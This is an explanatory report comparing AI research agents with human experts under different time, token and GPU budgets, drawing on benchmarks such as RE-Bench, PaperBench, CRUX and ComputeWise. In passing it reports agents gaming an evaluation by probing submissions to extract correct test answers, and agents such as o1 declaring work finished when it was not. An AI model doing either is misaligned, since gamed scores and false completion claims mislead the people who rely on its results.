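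For the human comparison, eight people who had or were studying for a PhD in machine learning worked on four of the papers under similar conditions, with three people trying each paper. After a week, Starace and colleagues let only the person with the best of the three attempts continue. On the three papers where work continued for 48 hours, people scored 41.4 per cent and OpenAI's o1 scored 26.6 per cent.

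People had four times as long as the agents' usual limit, but this probably isn't why they won. Starace and colleagues also let o1 run for 36 hours. It was ahead of the people at first, but its score barely rose after the first hour, and people overtook it after about 24 hours. Across all 20 papers, o1 scored 24.4 per cent with 12 hours and 26.0 per cent with 36. Changing the harness made much more difference than adding time. With the standard harness, o1 often stopped early, saying it had finished, and scored only 13.2 per cent. It scored 24.4 per cent with a version that removed its option to stop and prompted it to work in small steps. The same change lowered Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score from 21.0 to 16.1 per cent, so working longer doesn't fully explain o1's gain.

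The human score also benefited from selection, because it is the best of three attempts, while the agents' scores are averages over repeated runs. The best of three normally distributed scores is expected to be about 0.85 standard deviations above the mean. The 48 hours count only the winner's time, although two other people had worked on each paper for up to a week. But they include hours when experiments were running unattended, so the winner could have worked for much less than 48 hours.

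Agents' scores have risen since, but the newer figures don't show whether agents have passed people. *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research* (2026) compares a new harness, AiScientist, with the two original PaperBench harnesses and OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.5. On one of the 20 papers, about a statistical method called "batch and match", the agents scored between 45 and 61 per cent, but the human score of 41.4 per cent is an average over three papers, and papers differ in difficulty.

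### The case for "adequate labour"

The strongest argument that benchmarks are unfair to agents comes from *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher If You Let The AIs Use Adequate Labor* (2026), a post on the blog of Joel Becker, a METR researcher and another co-author of RE-Bench. In the post, labour means the work an agent does by using tokens, and it is adequate if the agent could keep using them until its performance plateaued. For readers who care about cost, the post gives another version, in which the agent can continue until it has cost more than a human would for the same task.

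Becker's main evidence comes from RE-Bench, whose tasks he and his colleagues thought were far beyond the models of 2024. When the first charts showed scores rising with the number of attempts, they expected the lines to flatten soon, and there seemed to be a slight bend between 12 and 20 attempts. They then collected more data and found that scores continued to rise with more attempts.

The post acknowledges that a single attempt usually plateaus. But on most RE-Bench tasks, the agent can see its score while it works, so a simple harness could run a series of short attempts and submit the highest-scoring one. The whole series would count as one long attempt that keeps improving. If so, the harness caused the plateau, rather than a limit in the model's ability.

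Becker thinks many other benchmarks have the same problem. One example is WeirdML, a set of 19 unusual machine-learning tasks. Its creator estimates that each would take a person a few hours, which would cost hundreds of dollars, while an agent's run costs at most a few dollars. Becker expects that recent models would do much better with a budget like the human one, and might solve the whole benchmark. On PaperBench, he accepts that the shorter limit for agents was reasonable in 2025, when their scores flattened within hours, but he expects models from April 2026 to make good use of more time. He makes a similar point about PostTrainBench.

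These are predictions, because the post doesn't report any new runs on the three benchmarks. How far they hold depends on whether an agent can tell a good attempt from a bad one. The RE-Bench task about choosing settings for a larger model hides the score, so Google DeepMind uses the average of the agent's attempts rather than the best, which the agent couldn't identify. Choosing is harder still on PaperBench, because agents never see the marking scheme. Twenty attempts at a paper would very likely include one that is well above average, but the agent might not submit it. If the evaluator uses the marking scheme to pick it out, the score includes help that a real user couldn't give.

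Returns also diminish as spending grows. A reader commented under Becker's post that returns to best-of-*k* are logarithmic at best, and probably somewhat worse. If scores are normally distributed, returns are slightly worse than logarithmic, because each doubling of the budget adds a little less than the one before. The lines for RE-Bench stayed straight on a logarithmic chart, which suggests that very good attempts were more common than a normal distribution would predict.

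If the score never stops rising, Becker's two versions of "adequate" give different budgets. The first sets no limit on spending because there is no plateau, while the second sets one based on human cost. Suppose a task costs $300 for a person and $3 per attempt for an agent. Then $300 pays for 100 attempts, and if the agent can see its score, the best should be about 2.5 standard deviations above its average. Another $300 would add only about 0.24 standard deviations. But if all the attempts share the same mistake, they will vary little, and even the first 100 won't help much.

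The limit also depends heavily on which costs the evaluator counts. In the interview, Parikh agreed that agents with 64 hours in total came close to what one expert achieved in eight. At the hourly costs assumed earlier, the money for an expert's eight hours would buy an agent 80 hours if we count only pay and tokens. If we add six H100s for both sides, it would buy about 37 hours, well short of 64. Agents still get more than four times as long as people for the same money, which supports Becker's view that comparisons at equal time understate their ability. The advantage is smaller on tasks that need many GPUs, because every extra attempt uses them again. It would be greatest on tasks like the Rust one, where tokens are almost the only cost of an attempt.

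### Why a short budget can mislead in both directions

A tight time limit can make agents look better than people while hiding much of what the agents can do. With half an hour per task on RE-Bench, the agents of 2024 averaged between 0 and 0.2, according to the interview. The best reached about 0.6 with 64 hours, so the half-hour average was at least two-thirds lower. Yet agents compared best with people at the half-hour limit, when people had hardly started writing code.

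The agents' fourfold lead at two hours may be exaggerated, because the experts had planned for eight hours and METR scored them partway through. With a real two-hour limit, the experts would probably have read less and scored higher, though the agents might still have led.

A single ratio between agents and people therefore means little without the time budget at which it was measured. The budget at which people overtake agents is more useful, and METR has since made it a separate measure. On RE-Bench in 2024, people overtook agents shortly before eight hours, and on PaperBench they overtook o1 after about 24 hours. Both results depended on the agents' progress stopping early. Later agents reach much higher scores within 32 hours, so on RE-Bench people probably now need a longer budget to overtake them, or the agents may stay ahead throughout.

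Every expert in RE-Bench stopped after eight hours, and most were still short of the reference solution. The human curve beyond that point comes entirely from combining different people's attempts, so it doesn't show how much one expert would improve with more time. A comparison with current agents would require data on what one expert can achieve with a week on the same task.

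## What have agents achieved with much larger budgets?

In 2026, several research groups let agents work for days or weeks, with far more money and GPU time than the usual benchmarks allow. In four of these projects, the agents matched or beat the human result the researchers had chosen for comparison.

The widest margin comes from alignment research, which tries to make AI systems behave as people intend. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, studied how to train a strong model when the only labels for its training examples come from a weaker model, which often gets them wrong. People would face a similar problem if they had to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The study measures success by the performance gap recovered:

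(accuracy of the trained model − accuracy of the weak model) / (accuracy with correct labels − accuracy of the weak model)

The models had to judge which of two chatbot answers was better. A score of 0 means the strong model was no better than the weak one, and 1 means it did as well as if it had learned from correct labels. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 worked in parallel, shared their findings on a forum, and reached 0.97 within five days.

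*Athanor* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) set four agents a larger version of the PostTrainBench task. The agents ran on Claude Opus 5.5, with eight GPUs each, and had to turn one small raw Qwen model into an assistant that does well on six tests at once. In 104 hours, they raised its average score from 15.9 to 67.3 out of 100, compared with 66.5 for the Qwen developer's own assistant version. On six matching tests that the agents never saw, their version scored 48.2 and the developer's scored 47.9. Both differences are small enough to be chance.

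Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes the AI company's attempt at another track of the NanoGPT speedrun. This track counts training steps instead of seconds, and contestants may change only the optimiser (the rule that adjusts the model during training) and related settings. Agents running on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 did about 10,000 training runs in two weeks. Their best result was 2,930 steps, compared with a human record of 2,990.

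In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents look for ways to train ten kinds of bad behaviour out of small models, including sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs). Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each behaviour for up to 48 hours. For seven of the behaviours, they also collected ideas from 28 experienced researchers, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea for all seven.

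| Project | Time | GPU time and cost | Agents' result | Human result | Human effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | 5 days (800 agent-hours) | about $18,000 for GPUs and tokens | 0.97 | 0.23 | two people for 7 days |
| Zhou and colleagues | 104 hours | 3,086 GPU-hours; about $11,800 with tokens | 67.3 | 66.5 | a company's development work, cost unknown |
| Prime Intellect | 2 weeks | about 14,000 GPU-hours; roughly $35,000 to $42,000 without tokens | 2,930 steps | 2,990 steps | many volunteers, cost unknown |
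| Chen and colleagues | up to 48 hours per behaviour | about 75 GPU-hours; up to $1,200 with tokens | ahead on 7 of 7 | behind on 7 of 7 | up to 8 hours per researcher |

Two of these costs are estimates. Prime Intellect used its own idle GPUs, which are priced in the table at the $2.50 to $3 an hour assumed earlier for an H100. They were H200s, which have more memory and would probably cost more to rent. The last row includes 75 GPU-hours for training about 150 methods for half an hour each, and $960 in tokens for five agents running for 48 hours at $4 an hour each. The estimate leaves out the GPU time for testing the methods.

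### What the people could do with their time

In the weak-to-strong study, the agents and the two human researchers may have cost about the same. If both researchers worked eight hours a day, they put in 112 hours between them. At $150 an hour, the rate Chen and colleagues pay human researchers, their time cost $16,800, not counting GPU time. But the researchers were only trying to get the most out of published methods, while the agents could invent and combine methods freely.

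The agents could also submit predictions any number of times and see the score each time. Some used this to extract correct answers, by changing a single prediction and checking whether the score rose. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that unlimited submissions in effect let the agents use the test data to choose between methods. The 0.97 may therefore partly reflect a close fit to that particular test.

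Feedback was even more unequal in the study with 28 researchers. Each researcher had up to eight hours to write down an idea, which the study's team then implemented and tested. The researchers couldn't see the result and try again. The agents tested about 150 methods for each behaviour, and each new method could build on earlier scores. Chen and colleagues say this is why they don't treat the result as a direct comparison. They add that the agents' best score is biased upwards because it is the highest of many noisy scores.

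Money was not the main difference here either. Eight hours of a researcher's time cost $1,200, about as much as the agents' whole budget for one behaviour. On the four behaviours where at least one human idea worked, the agents needed 8.6 hours on average to beat the best one. On the other three, every human idea either failed to improve the target model or damaged its general abilities so much that the idea didn't count.

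A further experiment suggests that the agents' advantage came more from repeated testing than from better initial ideas. Chen and colleagues launched 30 new runs that each started from a human idea, and 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. Both groups ended with similar scores. People might have improved their ideas just as much with 150 tests, but the researchers didn't try this.

On the NanoGPT track, the agents relied on the people they were competing with, whose public submissions they could read. The winning recipe used several of those contestants' techniques. When Prime Intellect ran a session in which every idea had to pass a novelty check, the agents did not improve on the baseline. The final session began because people had since overtaken the agents. Staff stepped in about 100 times over the two weeks, usually to see what an agent was doing, but sometimes to enforce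 the rules or restart it. During the first session, Claude sat idle for about 22 hours because it repeatedly treated its work as finished.

Nobody outside the company knows what the human result for the Qwen model cost. The company also trained its small models on the outputs of its own much larger ones. The agents couldn't call a stronger model, though much of the public data they used came from stronger models. The agents also worked directly towards the six tests, while a company has to build an assistant for many other uses.

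The near-tie depends on one of those tests, in which the model does household tasks in a text-based simulation. Without it, the agents' model falls about four points behind the developer's assistant on both sets of tests, under the run's tighter limits on answer length. The developer has also released a version that reasons at length before answering, which scored well ahead of the agents' model, with 80.5 on the tests the agents worked towards and 63.0 on the hidden ones.

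### Whether the gains carried over to other models

A method found with a large budget is worth more if it works beyond the small models used to find it. Wen and colleagues applied two of their agents' methods to mathematics and programming data. Both methods worked on mathematics, but only the best one worked on programming.

Wen and colleagues then tried one method in Anthropic's own training system, on Claude Sonnet 4. It improved the score by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. The same method had recovered 0.78 of the gap in the original experiment, a strong result but not the agents' best. They suspect that they applied it badly, because it needs a measure of how strongly the model prefers one answer to another, and they tried only the simplest way of getting that measure. A single failed attempt doesn't show that such methods can't work on large models, but there hasn't been a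 successful one.

The methods for removing bad behaviours held up better. For each of the ten behaviours, the agents' top method also improved the score on a test the agents hadn't seen. The methods that Chen and colleagues selected for further testing still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

In a test closer to what an AI company might do, Chen and colleagues also asked agents running on Claude Sonnet 5 to improve an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8 that hadn't yet had most of Anthropic's alignment training. The agents tested over 50 sets of training data in about 60 hours. With the best set, the model scored 65 per cent on an automated audit of its behaviour, compared with 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released. The agents had been optimising for that audit, so the gap might be wider on a different one.

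### What the extra money bought

All four projects show what agents can do with a large budget, but not how much worse they would have done with a small one. Measuring the difference requires running the same model on the same task with both budgets.

Zhou and colleagues tracked Athanor's best score against the money spent so far. It reached about 50 after $1,100, about 60 after $2,400 and about 66 after $10,300. The first 34 points gained cost roughly $32 each, the next ten $130 each, and the last six $1,300 each. Returns diminished even on a logarithmic scale. Roughly doubling the spending from $1,100 added ten points, and then roughly quadrupling it added only six. At $2,400, the run had already reached about nine-tenths of its final score.

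Only $1,074 of this money, or 9 per cent, went on the agents' inference, because they spent 87 per cent of their time waiting for training jobs and tests. A cap on tokens alone would not have limited most of the spending.

Zhou and colleagues think progress slowed because the agents tried too few different ideas. All four chose the same public dataset as their main source within the first hour. In the last two days, they averaged closely related models and retrained them on their own outputs, but added no new training data to the model they eventually submitted.

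A more varied team might have gone further, but the evidence is mixed. In the weak-to-strong study, nine agents with different starting directions improved faster and finished higher than nine with none. Chen and colleagues found no such benefit when they gave five agents five different human ideas. Agent 3 in the Athanor run tried a fresh start with other data, but dropped it because the model scored about 55 when the team's best was near 62.

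In August 2026, Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* reported a larger experiment on the same NanoGPT track, with 153 runs across 18 models. Each run had eight H200s and no internet access. The agents started from a recipe that needed 3,290 steps, and the human record had by then fallen to 2,600 steps. The table shows five models' best results after 24 hours and at the end of a longer run. The percentages are the share of the gap between 3,290 and 2,600 that each model had closed.

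| Model | After 24 hours | Final result | Length of run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3,010 steps (41%) | 2,726 steps (82%) | 8.7 days |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3,045 steps (36%) | 2,920 steps (54%) | 2.9 days |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,180 steps (16%) | 3,018 steps (39%) | 3.0 days |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 steps (19%) | 3,042 steps (36%) | 6.1 days |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 3,240 steps (7%) | 3,232 steps (8%) | 3.7 days |

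If the runs had been capped at 24 hours, Fable 5 would have made only half of its final improvement, while Muse Spark would have made almost all of its own. Opus 4.8 would have been slightly behind GPT-5.6 Sol, although its full run ended ahead and took half as long. At the H100 prices above, the GPUs would cost about $500 for Fable 5's first day and between $4,200 and $5,000 for its whole run. The whole run would therefore cost almost nine times as much as the first day and produce twice the improvement.

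These figures come from selected runs. For most models, Prime Intellect started at least three runs, compared them after about 24 hours and continued only the most promising one. Two runs of the same model typically differed by about 54 steps at that point, so the order of Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol after one day could be due to chance. Fable 5's later gain of 284 steps is much too large to be explained by that variation. It also can't be the result of one lucky training run, because a record counted only if the average of eight training runs met the target.

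Fable 5 beat the agents' record from May by about 200 steps without seeing any other contestant's work during the run. But Prime Intellect found no fundamentally new method in any of the runs. The winning techniques all resembled published ones, which the models could have learned about in training. Stronger models stood out by repeating borderline tests, returning to ideas that had failed under an earlier recipe, and removing components that no longer helped.

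### Two problems or five

Another comparison of one model at different budgets comes from mathematics. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) presents 68 unsolved problems posed or popularised by the mathematician Paul Erdős. An agent has to prove or disprove each statement in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. It gets one attempt per problem, with $300 for tokens and 72 hours to work.

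GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, at a cost of $218 and $247, and four other models solved none. Every failed attempt ran out of budget, whereas in most of the attempts in AISI's tests, agents stopped with tokens left. Epoch AI then gave the same version of GPT-6 Astra more attempts, with larger budgets and different harnesses. Across all attempts, the model solved five problems, and total spending rose from about $20,000 to over $220,000.

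The $300 cap hid some of GPT-6 Astra's ability. Its four successful attempts at the three additional problems cost $363, $405, $617 and $1,384, so all four would have failed under the original limit. Other changes besides the larger cap may also have helped, including the harness and repeated attempts, which seem to have mattered because the model solved two of the problems in only one of three attempts each. Epoch AI says the model's score on the benchmark is still 3 per cent, because the further attempts didn't follow a fixed protocol.

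Most of the extra money went on failed attempts, including 172 at the 63 problems that GPT-6 Astra never solved. Epoch AI's list of costs implies that all the successful attempts together cost at most $5,400, less than 3 per cent of the total. Counting the failures, each additional problem solved cost about $67,000. Someone who saw only the successful proofs would conclude that a solution to an unsolved problem costs a few hundred dollars.

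Writing proofs in Lean also uses up budget. An OpenAI model's solution to another Erdős problem took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language, but the later Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to prove a known result that Lean's library lacked. An agent could therefore find a correct argument and run out of money while translating it into Lean. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, warn that scores may substantially underestimate mathematical ability for this reason.

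The number of solved problems had risen to 17 of the 68 by 29 October 2026, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). This total includes solutions by both people and AI systems, many of them from a single release of proofs by OpenAI. The count alone doesn't show whether the additional solutions came from larger budgets or better models.

### Missing failures and automatic scores

Adamczewski and Bloom designed their benchmark partly in response to a complaint by the mathematician Terence Tao about AI results in mathematics: "Successes are announced and failures are not." Without the number of failed attempts, nobody can work out a success rate or an average cost. METR sees the same bias towards announcing successes in reports of agents' contributions to optimisation problems, including the NanoGPT speedrun.

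The projects in this section vary in how much they disclose. Epoch AI reports the outcome for every problem, Prime Intellect describes its failed novelty session, and Wen and colleagues report the disappointing test on Claude Sonnet 4. Athanor's main result comes from a single campaign, so it can't show how often another team of agents would do as well. The $11,800 doesn't include the earlier campaigns that Zhou and colleagues used to find and fix problems in their system, and the $18,000 for the weak-to-strong result doesn't include the many development runs before it.

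All these tasks also have an automatic score. The CRUX agents did poorly on open-ended questions that had no such score, despite budgets of thousands of dollars. Success on the NanoGPT track is therefore weak evidence about research where someone must first decide what to measure.

An automatic score helps most when it also takes little compute to produce. Chen and colleagues point out that their agents could try hundreds of ideas because each needed only about half an hour of training on one GPU. They expect some harder alignment failures to appear only after a model has been working for days. If one test took two days on one GPU, the 75 GPU-hours used to test 150 methods would be enough to test only one.

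## Do agents make use of the budget they are given?

A larger budget raises an agent's score only if the agent uses it for work that helps. Some agents stop well before their budget runs out. On PaperBench, o1 often stopped early and reported that it had finished, and on PostTrainBench the evaluators had to prompt GPT-5.5 by hand each time it stopped before its ten hours were up. Other agents keep their GPUs running to the end, but on experiments that can't change the answer. The CRUX shadow evaluations show early stopping in detail, and a benchmark called ComputeWise measures the compute wasted on uninformative experiments.

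### Two research questions and $3,000 each

In the shadow evaluations, a paper's authors grade an agent's attempt at their own research question. Kirgis and colleagues chose two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. The authors had already spent months on the same problems, and they worded the questions without hinting at a solution.

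One question was whether researchers can break a language model's personality into separate traits and control each one by changing the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. The other was about TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data such as patient records. The agent had to design a detector that warns users when new data differ so much from the old that TabPFN has become less accurate, without access to the right answers for the new data.

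Both agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, an open-source harness. They could check at any time how much was left of their $3,000 in API credit, their GPU credit and their six days. They could also send their drafts to a second model and to outside AI reviewing services for review.

The agents handled the engineering well. They repaired broken GPU machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. But the original authors gave the personality paper 2 out of 6, a "reject", and the TabPFN paper 1, a "strong reject". The agent on the personality paper had spent just over a third of its API credit (roughly $1,000), and the agent on the TabPFN paper about 40 per cent (roughly $1,200).

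They also made little use of their time. The team instructed them to explore for 48 hours before writing anything, unless a reviewing agent judged the exploration sufficient. The personality agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The TabPFN agent rejected all six approaches it considered within 14 hours, with more than 100 hours left. It then wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. AI reviewers rejected its drafts ten times in a row, and it mostly responded by adding caveats. One of the agents declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after another rejection.

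The logs show the agents checking their budgets often, so lack of information doesn't explain this. Kirgis and colleagues suspect that models trained on human writing don't realise how much an agent can do in an hour. An agent could read and edit its whole paper hundreds of times in an afternoon. They also point out that the agents had to produce a paper and couldn't decline, which may have pushed the TabPFN agent towards writing up a negative result.

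### Would more compute have produced better papers?

According to Kirgis and colleagues, the original authors worked on their papers for much longer than six days, and their training runs used far more GPU-hours. The agents might therefore have failed because they had only a fraction of the human budget.

The study gives several reasons to doubt this. Neither agent used all its resources. The reviewers objected mainly to how the agents chose experiments and data and responded to criticism, rather than to the number of experiments. The budget was also based on the authors' estimates for one research question, not for the whole paper. Kirgis and colleagues expect that more time would have led to longer papers with the same faults.

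The TabPFN review strongly supports them. Viet Nguyen, the original paper's lead author, wrote that the agent tried a few signals from inside the model and then concluded that no such signal could work. He suggested tests on more real datasets but said they wouldn't change his score.

David Africa's review of the personality paper supports them less clearly. He criticised the agent for picking its five traits by hand and measuring them by counting typical words, and neither problem comes from a shortage of compute. But he also thought the small training sets were largely to blame for some of the failed experiments, and said that running the experiments he suggested could raise his score. The agent had nearly two-thirds of its API credit left, so the token cap didn't prevent it from running more.

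The original TabPFN study, since published as *When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026), provides another check on the agent's conclusion. It describes a detector that briefly retrains the last part of the model to stay correct on a labelled sample of the old data while contradicting the model's own predictions on the new data. These aims conflict when the new data resemble the old, which keeps the error on the labelled sample high. They conflict less when the new data are very different, so the error falls further. The detector raises an alarm if the error is unusually low compared with 50 trial runs on ordinary data. On 14 datasets, it matched or beat the existing methods at detecting harmful changes, so the TabPFN agent was wrong to conclude that signals from inside the model couldn't help.

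Nguyen and colleagues say they used "tens of GPU-hours" in total on a single H100. The reviewers who rejected the CRUX agents' papers say the agents used hundreds of GPU-hours on their experiments. The published figure for the TabPFN question doesn't fit the claim that the original researchers used far more GPU time than the agents.

The published total may leave out failed and preliminary experiments, which can account for most of a project's compute. Under NeurIPS guidelines, authors should disclose whether the whole project used more compute than the reported experiments, but Nguyen and colleagues give only one figure. In *IADR* (2026), an unrelated paper on simulating physical processes, the listed training runs took 284 GPU-hours and the whole project took more than 2,900. If the TabPFN project also used ten times its published total, it would have needed hundreds of GPU-hours, about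 as many as the agents used. A shortage of GPU time is therefore unlikely to explain why the agent failed on this question, though the authors did have months to think about it.

*Persona Cartography* (2026), the published version of the personality study, probably used more GPU time than the agent. It covers three families of models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, while the agent's largest model had 14 billion. But it also used an established psychological framework with five personality traits, and checked its AI grader against a panel validated by people. Choosing an established set of traits would have used almost none of the agent's budget and answered one of Africa's main objections.

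### The run that did exhaust its tokens

Unspent credit shows only that the token cap didn't stop those two agents, and the cap did stop a third. To check whether OpenClaw caused the poor results, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's harness. They kept the time and API budgets the same but added a loop that restarted the agent whenever it stopped with budget left. Before each restart, another copy of the model reviewed the draft.

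This was the agent that ran out of API credit after just over two days. It spent most of its credit trying out different hypotheses before it began to test one on a larger scale. The last few hundred dollars paid for only a couple of drafts of the paper, which ended up with badly formatted figures and no appendices. Kirgis and colleagues say that the shortage of tokens partly explains why the experiments were too small.

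Their reply to the budget objection therefore doesn't cover this run. A larger cap would probably have paid for bigger experiments and a more finished paper, but the paper might still not have been good, because the agent had no new method to test. The agent could also have done more within the same cap by setting aside $1,000 at the start for the larger experiments.

The study also suggests that spending more on inference can help. Before the main experiments, the team ran Opus 4.8 on both questions with its reasoning switched off, so it didn't work through problems at length before acting. Those agents skimmed the literature, wrote much worse papers and finished within a few days. Kirgis and colleagues conclude that more reasoning improved the results, and they tentatively expect that still more reasoning per step would help but more time or other resources would not.

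The comparison is loose because the team also revised the harness and its instructions after the early runs, and the original authors never graded those papers. But reasoning consumes tokens, so inference spending explains at least part of the difference. The agents in the main runs may have been unable to spend their leftover credit on deeper reasoning, because the team had chosen the reasoning setting in advance. It hadn't used the highest setting because agents often timed out with it in trial runs. An agent can therefore leave half its tokens unspent and still do better in a harness that makes it reason more at each step.

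### When a busy GPU does no useful work

An agent can also waste its budget by doing experiments in the wrong order. The personality agent repeated its main negative finding on several model sizes, using about seven GPU-hours each time. It later tested a rival method with the same training budget, and the result overturned the paper's main claim. Testing the rival first might have saved most of that GPU time.

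*ComputeWise* (Pakhomov, Pakhomova et al., 2026) measured this kind of waste. The usual measure, utilisation, is the share of time that the GPUs are busy, so it counts a pointless training run as good use. *ComputeWise* instead divided the time an agent took to reach a correct answer with supporting evidence by the time a careful schedule would take. Idle hours count as much as useful ones in this ratio, because the agent holds its GPUs until it answers.

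Running hundreds of such tests on real hardware would be expensive, so the researchers built a simulated GPU. When an agent's script starts a training job, a modified version of PyTorch, a common tool for training AI models, finds a recording of a real run with the same script and settings. The job then takes as long as the original did and returns the same results, which the agent uses to decide what to run next. Since every result is on record, the researchers also know the right answer and how much work it requires.

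In one of the nine tasks, the agent has four GPUs and must decide which of nine optimisers to adopt. An optimiser qualifies if training with it takes at most 25 per cent longer than with the current one and reaches a loss (prediction error) at least 0.005 lower after 1,000 steps. The files list 50 training runs, five for each of the nine candidates and five for the current optimiser.

For eight of the nine candidates, the log of the first run shows within half an hour that the candidate can't qualify. A careful engineer would stop those runs at once and complete only the five runs for the remaining candidate and the five for the current optimiser. Claude Opus 5.5 ran all 50 to the end and gave the right answer, but took almost five times as long as the engineer would have.

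| | Claude Opus 5.5 | Careful schedule |
|---|---|---|
| Time to the answer | 19.0 hours | 4.0 hours |
| GPU-hours held | 76 | 16 |
| GPU-hours spent on training | 70.6 | 15.4 |
| Share of time GPUs were busy | 93% | 97% |
| Cost at $6.88 per GPU-hour | about $520 | about $110 |

The two schedules look almost equally efficient when measured by utilisation. The agent's tokens cost only about $2, so a cap on tokens would not have limited the waste. The GPU price is more than double the H100 price assumed earlier, but even at $2.50 to $3 an hour, the GPUs would have cost around 100 times as much as the tokens.

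The careful schedule has some unfair advantages. It was designed with knowledge of which candidate would qualify, and without that knowledge its lead would be about 9 per cent smaller. The agent also had some reason to do five runs per optimiser, because the task's files listed them. But Pakhomov and colleagues calculate that an agent could have started all five runs for every candidate, stopped each run once the result was clear from its log, and still finished in 6.5 hours.

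GPUs don't always dominate the cost. In the CRUX experiments, a few hundred GPU-hours would have cost roughly as much as the agents' tokens. GPUs dominate most when an agent makes a few quick decisions and then waits hours for training.

### Where the GPU time went

Across 148 runs with eight models, agents used 52 per cent of their GPU time on work needed for the answer and 22 per cent on unnecessary work. The GPUs were idle for the remaining 26 per cent. About a quarter of the runs that reached a supported answer took at least twice as long as the careful schedule.

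The type of waste depended on the task. In the first three tasks below, the agent had to complete a table of results, so every job was necessary. In the others, it had to reach a decision under a rule that made some jobs unnecessary. Some rows don't add up to 100 because of rounding.

| Task | Needed | Unneeded | Idle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table of 40 evaluations, listed in the instructions | 71% | 1% | 28% |
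| The same table, without the list | 71% | 2% | 28% |
| Table of 38 evaluations, on eight GPUs | 53% | 1% | 46% |
| Find which compression methods keep a model accurate | 23% | 38% | 39% |
| Choose among five optimiser setups | 66% | 20% | 15% |
| The same choice with different recordings | 67% | 20% | 13% |
| Choose among nine optimisers | 22% | 69% | 9% |
| Find the best of three optimisers, with 95% confidence | 42% | 40% | 17% |
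| Choose among seven ways to filter training data | 70% | 0% | 30% |

On the results tables, most of the idle time came from one evaluation that took 8.1 hours. On the first task, it was number 36 in a list of 40. Agents typically started it 3.4 hours into their runs, so they couldn't finish before about 11.5 hours. An agent that started it first could have completed the first table in just over nine hours. No file gave the length of the jobs, but agents could have found the longest by running a short trial of each on the simulated GPU. Some idle time was unavoidable on the eight-GPU task, where even the best schedule left GPUs empty while the long evaluation finished.

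GPUs can also sit idle because another step is slow. Claude Opus 5.5 did the data-filtering task three times, with the same 16 training jobs each time, and took between 1.74 and 3.68 hours. In the slowest run, all four GPUs sat idle for two hours because the agent prepared each dataset with a single CPU process, a delay that more GPUs would not have shortened.

These percentages aren't estimates for AI research in general, because Pakhomov and colleagues selected tasks on which agents waste time. They screened 28 realistic designs and dropped 12 because agents wasted too little time on them. They kept a task only if at least two of three models typically took at least 1.25 times as long as the careful schedule, and if simple fixes didn't solve the problem for at least one Claude model. An agent on an ordinary research project could waste much less time, or waste it in ways that these tasks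 don't cover.

The simulator also overstated some of the waste. Two small evaluations that share a real GPU slow each other down less than the simulator assumed. Correcting for this in one results table reduced Opus 5.5's typical ratio from 1.41 to 1.23.

Agents waste GPU time on other tasks too, and so do people. Pakhomov and colleagues cite a study of an earlier research agent in which 46 per cent of the agent's attempts ran into a bug it had already met in the same run. In the Athanor campaign, jobs held the GPUs 93 per cent of the time, but the chips were busy for only about 75 per cent. Pakhomov and colleagues also cite a 2019 analysis by Jeon and colleagues of a shared GPU cluster that people used to train their models. On average, successful jobs there spent 62 per cent of their GPU time after coming within 0.1 per cent of their lowest training loss, though some of that training may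 have been worthwhile for other reasons.

### Why asking agents to be efficient didn't work

Pakhomov and colleagues first tried three simple remedies with two smaller models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5. One was a sentence asking the agent to finish as fast as it could. In the eight runs with usable results, agents still typically took 1.43 times as long as the careful schedule.

The second was a sentence asking the agent to keep every GPU busy until all the runs were finished. The third was a scheduler, a program that starts waiting jobs whenever a GPU becomes free. Both were meant to reduce the share of time that GPUs sat idle while a job was ready to start. That share was 5.9 per cent without help, 0.5 per cent with the sentence and 2.6 per cent with the scheduler. But the share of GPU time spent on unneeded work rose from 21 per cent to 26 per cent with the sentence and 25 per cent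 with the scheduler.

An agent can easily fill the GPUs by running everything on offer, as the choice among nine optimisers shows. Without help, agents launched fewer than the full 50 training runs in three of six attempts. With either remedy, they launched 49 or 50 in all twelve attempts. The wording of the second remedy may have encouraged this, since it mentioned finishing "all the runs", but the scheduler had a similar effect.

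Both remedies worked well on simple lists of jobs that all had to be done. Given 14 short jobs, Sonnet 5.5 divided them among the GPUs in advance and took 1.45 times as long as the best schedule, because three GPUs ran out of work before the fourth. The extra sentence brought this down to 1.02 times and the scheduler to 1.08. A reminder is therefore enough when the only problem is fitting jobs onto GPUs, but it doesn't help an agent decide which jobs matter.

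Other studies have found that such remedies can make results worse. Pakhomov and colleagues cite an experiment on MLE-bench, a benchmark of machine-learning competitions, in which automatic reminders about low GPU or processor use reduced agents' scores. In ResearchGym, giving agents a tool for running jobs in parallel led to coordination failures and poorer results.

### Planning before the first job

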